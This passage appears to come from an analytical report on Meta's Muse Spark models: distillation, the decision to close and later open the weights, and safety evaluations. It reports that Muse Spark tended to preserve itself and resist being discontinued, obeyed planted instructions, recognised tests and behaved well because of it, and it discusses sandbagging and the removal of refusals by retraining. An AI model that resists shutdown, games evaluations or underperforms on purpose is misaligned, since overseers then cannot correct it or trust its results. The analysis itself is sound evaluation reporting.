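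Zuckerberg nevertheless defended distillation in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. He wrote that some people had "tried to frame distillation as harmful", and supported the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that the United States will not lead in open models if it restricts this kind of learning. He also complained that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do. But he opposed limiting access to foreign open models, and instead wanted American ones to become the best in the world.

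Taken literally, the principle that one may learn from whatever one can observe goes well beyond what Meta has admitted to doing. It would cover the answers of closed models, since anyone who pays for such a model can observe them. Zuckerberg did not say whether the principle should override a contract that the user has accepted. The principle would also leave Meta with little ground to object if a rival distilled Muse Spark. Meta says it distilled its own small Muse Glimmer models from Muse Spark, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

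The essay is somewhat inconsistent here. Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and supported export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down. Yet distillation is one way a lab short of chips can catch up, by learning from a model that someone else has already paid to train. If the lead matters that much, the companies asking for restrictions on distillation have a point. Zuckerberg could reply that restrictions would bind American developers more tightly than Chinese ones, who are harder to sue. That is plausible, but it concerns enforcement and doesn't show that unrestricted distillation is harmless.

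### Microsoft's model without an outside teacher

In June 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of which it uses on each token. The company promoted the model as trained "without distillation from third-party models". Microsoft AI, which trained it, used no model-written text in pre-training and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. The web has so many chatbot answers that a developer who downloads enough of it without filtering will train on other companies' outputs by accident.

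The model also learned to reason without first seeing examples of reasoning from another model. Microsoft relied on reinforcement learning and on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of closely related models. The team argued that models acquire abilities faster through distillation, but that abilities acquired by imitation are less robust and harder to steer during long reinforcement learning runs.

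MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 across a wide range of tests. So a well-funded lab can build a strong model without a rival's answers. The scores are much weaker evidence that distillation does lasting damage, because Microsoft's model also differs from distilled ones in its data, size and training methods. A fair test would be to train the same model twice, once with a teacher model's answers and once without, and then give both versions the same reinforcement learning.

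Even Microsoft used some of its rivals' work to build MAI-Thinking-1. Besides OpenAI's vocabulary, it used a small Qwen model to find documents with similar meanings, so that it could remove near-duplicates from the training data. The Qwen model did not generate any of that data.

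## Closed at launch, open weights six months later

The reasons reported in December 2025 for keeping Avocado closed were mostly commercial. Meta wanted a model it could charge for, after years of giving Llama away, and Wang preferred closed models. Some people at the company were also angry that DeepSeek, a competitor, had drawn on Llama.

Zuckerberg had already left room for such a decision. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". This was more guarded than the Llama 4 launch a few months earlier, but it did not commit Meta to either opening or closing Avocado.

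### The April decision

Muse Spark was closed when Meta launched it on 8 April. The company hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Wang said on the technology podcast Core Memory that Muse Spark itself was "not suitable for open sourcing".

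The best evidence for a safety reason behind the closed launch is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta assessed the model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably supervise or stop an AI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company tests models before and after adding safeguards, and holds open and closed models to the same standards.

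A model reaches "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta can still release it if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". The final rating therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards in a particular product, so the same weights could pass in a chatbot that Meta runs but fail as a download.

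Meta judged that Muse Spark would likely be "high risk" in chemistry and biology without its safeguards. This means Meta could not rule out that the model could help build a weapon, not that anyone had shown it could. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Muse Spark scored 49.7, about the same as GPT-5.4. It was weaker at using biological design software, scoring 46.2 to GPT-5.4's 58.5.

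Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on skills that could help someone use a chemical or biological weapon. On chemical threats, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model 53.3. On biological threats, that open model led 56.3 to 50.0, and on carrying out an operation both scored 92.0. The other two open models scored much lower on all three tests. Judging by these scores, someone looking for this kind of help could already download a model about as capable as Muse Spark, except in chemistry. That weakens the safety case for withholding the weights, though the gap in chemistry is not trivial.

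### Safeguards that don't travel with the weights

Some of Meta's safeguards are part of the model and would remain in a downloaded copy. The company filtered the training data, trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, and taught it the reasons behind its safety rules so that it could handle situations the rules did not cover. Someone who downloaded the model could try to train the refusals away. Filtering is harder to undo, because they would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But Meta presumably filtered the data before it tested the model and found it likely to be "high risk", so filtering alone was not enough.

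Other safeguards run on Meta's servers. Guardrails in the product catch some of what the model misses, automated systems monitor live traffic, and Meta looks for people who persistently try to misuse the model. Meta might notice if someone asked Meta AI a hundred suspicious questions about toxins, but it wouldn't see the same questions if that person ran the model on their own computer.

Muse Spark's best results are on the refusal tests in the first two rows below. Meta ran those tests on the deployed system, so they measure the model and its guardrails together. The weights alone may well refuse less often.

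| Test (April 2026) | Safer score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | High | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Refusing requests about chemical agents | High | 99.4 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Giving in to attempts at cyber misuse | Low | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Giving in to persistent jailbreaks | Low | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
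| Carrying out harmful multi-step tasks | Low | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Obeying instructions planted by an attacker | Low | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Agentic misalignment | Low | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark was much weaker as an agent. It carried out more harmful tasks than any of the three rivals, and was the easiest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Meta pointed out that most of these attacks only work if the user has connected outside tools to the model, which Meta AI did not support at the time. That is a reasonable defence of launching the app, but it would not have justified releasing the weights, because anyone who has them can connect whatever tools they like.

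The agentic misalignment test places a model in staged situations to see whether it will act against the people it works for, perhaps to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark scored 47.7, far worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored 0.0. Meta reported that the model tended to try to preserve itself and resist being discontinued. Meta still rated the loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", because it judged that the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that would make such behaviour catastrophic.

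### Apollo's finding

Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, tested a nearly finished version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate it had observed of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Its honesty in such tests is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

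Meta found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Most were external tests with publicly available materials, some of which the model may have seen in training.

Apollo's finding casts more doubt on the tests of behaviour than on the tests of capability. A model can pass a behaviour test by behaving well only while it is being tested, but to look less capable than it is, it has to give bad answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta did not find sufficient evidence of sandbagging, and the model almost never mentioned being tested during Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

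Sandbagging would also have made little difference in chemistry and biology, where the model was already rated "high risk" before safeguards. It could have mattered more in cybersecurity, where Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" in large part because of weak test results. For example, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. Meta acknowledged that tests of behaviour cannot rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make a whole evaluation look credible. There is no sign that Muse Spark was that sophisticated, but its good results on honesty and scheming are less trustworthy than its results on biology questions.

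### Higher risk in July, open weights in August

Without safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was more dangerous than the April model. In its July report, Meta kept the "high risk" rating for chemistry and biology and said it could no longer rule out the same rating for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating was cautious, because the new version solved 92.9% of Cybench challenges but was still poor at more realistic attacks, scoring 0.5 on a test where GPT-5.5 scored 26.0. Meta again concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

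But the model had also become harder to misuse. In testing, attacks using planted instructions succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9% for the April model. Meta tested agents without system-level defences, so this resistance was in the weights, and downloaded copies would keep it unless further training removed it.

The agentic misalignment score fell from 47.7 to 1.1 with Muse Spark 1.1. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the model's score on a test of situational awareness, or how well it understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The model may really have been better behaved, or it may have become better at recognizing when it was being tested.

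Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August, and five days later promised to release its weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The promise came on 10 August, alongside Zuckerberg's essay. Meta also released Muse Glimmer that day under the Apache 2.0 licence. Glimmer was easier to release openly. It is much smaller, with 30 billion weights, and its documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its risks "moderate or lower" and describes safeguards trained into the model, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action.

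Zuckerberg argued that open models give power to individuals and prevent a centralization of AI that could harm safety and the economy. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he wrote that restricting them would be a mistake and that Meta would resume releasing "some" of them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". He thus attributed the timing to the state of the lab rather than to any change in how safe its models were.

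Zuckerberg announced one new safety measure, an independent board that would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

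### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights on 15 October, six months after it launched the first Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion weights, of which the model uses 42 billion on each token. The model can take in a million tokens at once. Meta showed it running on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, which is enough if each weight takes one byte. A person with that equipment can use the model without sending requests to anyone's server.

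The open-weights model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026), a post by Meta engineers who work on PyTorch. Because it came out after version 1.3, many observers suspected that it was the newer model, damaged by the safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers this unlikely. If it is version 1.2, the extra training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point, and 1.2 was the version Meta had promised. The confusion is understandable because the open model and version 1.3 share a base model, according to the PyTorch post. Meta therefore held back mainly the later training of 1.3.

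The licence is Meta's own and much stricter than Glimmer's. By Lambert's reading, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", users must follow a list of acceptable uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, and it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. This is awkward for Zuckerberg, who had broadly defended distillation in August. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

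Less safety evidence was available at release than the length of the April report might suggest. Meta wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", published detailed results in a model card, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The April report was also dated after the launch, but Meta could have withdrawn the April model if the report had revealed a problem. It can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Meta did not say in the announcement whether the new board had reviewed the release.

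Meta also didn't explain there why it could open weights in October when Wang had considered Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. It opened a later version, not the April model, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But the later version was more capable, so the change needs more explanation.

The closest thing to an explanation is the extra safety training, which was meant to make the model robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses the main problem with the April safeguards, many of which ran on Meta's servers, but it protects much less against people who retrain the model. On the day of the release, Meta's engineers advertised software for retraining the model on a company's code, and the same software can be used to remove its refusals. Careful businesses will follow the model card's recommendation to add further guardrails, but malicious users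 will ignore it.

### Safety or commerce?

Several facts support the view that safety drove the closure. In April, Meta considered its model likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and the company relied partly on safeguards that would not have worked on a downloaded copy. Muse Spark also had serious weaknesses as an agent, but closed access through Meta AI kept the risks from them mostly theoretical. Meta then acted roughly as a cautious company would by releasing the weights of a small model with lower risk ratings first and giving the large one more safety training before its release.

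The April test results can't have given Meta the idea of closing Avocado, because reports that the company might do so appeared in December, before it had finished even the first stage of training the model. General worries about safety, like those Zuckerberg expressed in July 2025, could have played a part, but the reported reasons were money, Wang's preference and DeepSeek.

A commercial motive also fits what Meta did next. It offered the API to selected partners in April and began selling access in July. *Life After Llama* interpreted the April offer as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By the time Meta released the weights for version 1.2, it had already released version 1.3 and, three days earlier, Muse Wonder, and it kept both closed. The licence lets small companies use the open model for free but requires large ones to negotiate. Patience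 sees the return to open models as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware the company doesn't control.

Releasing the weights also gave up little competitive advantage by then, because better open models already existed. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The existence of better open models also supports the safety account, because one more model adds less danger when people can already download stronger ones, so it doesn't help separate the two motives.

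European law may have given Meta another reason to release open weights. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. But Muse Spark Open's licence has so many conditions that the model may not count as free and open, and it is large enough that it could well be classed as a systemic risk. Glimmer is much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

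In October, Wang said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities". Constantin contrasts this with Zuckerberg's comment five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements can be reconciled, since a company can release a model through an app and still keep its weights private.

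Commercial interests probably explain more of Meta's decision to close Avocado than safety does, and almost all of its choice of which version to open. Safety seems to have affected how Meta opened that version. If danger had been the only obstacle to opening version 1.3, Meta could have given it the same extra training and released it instead, since both versions were built on the same base model.
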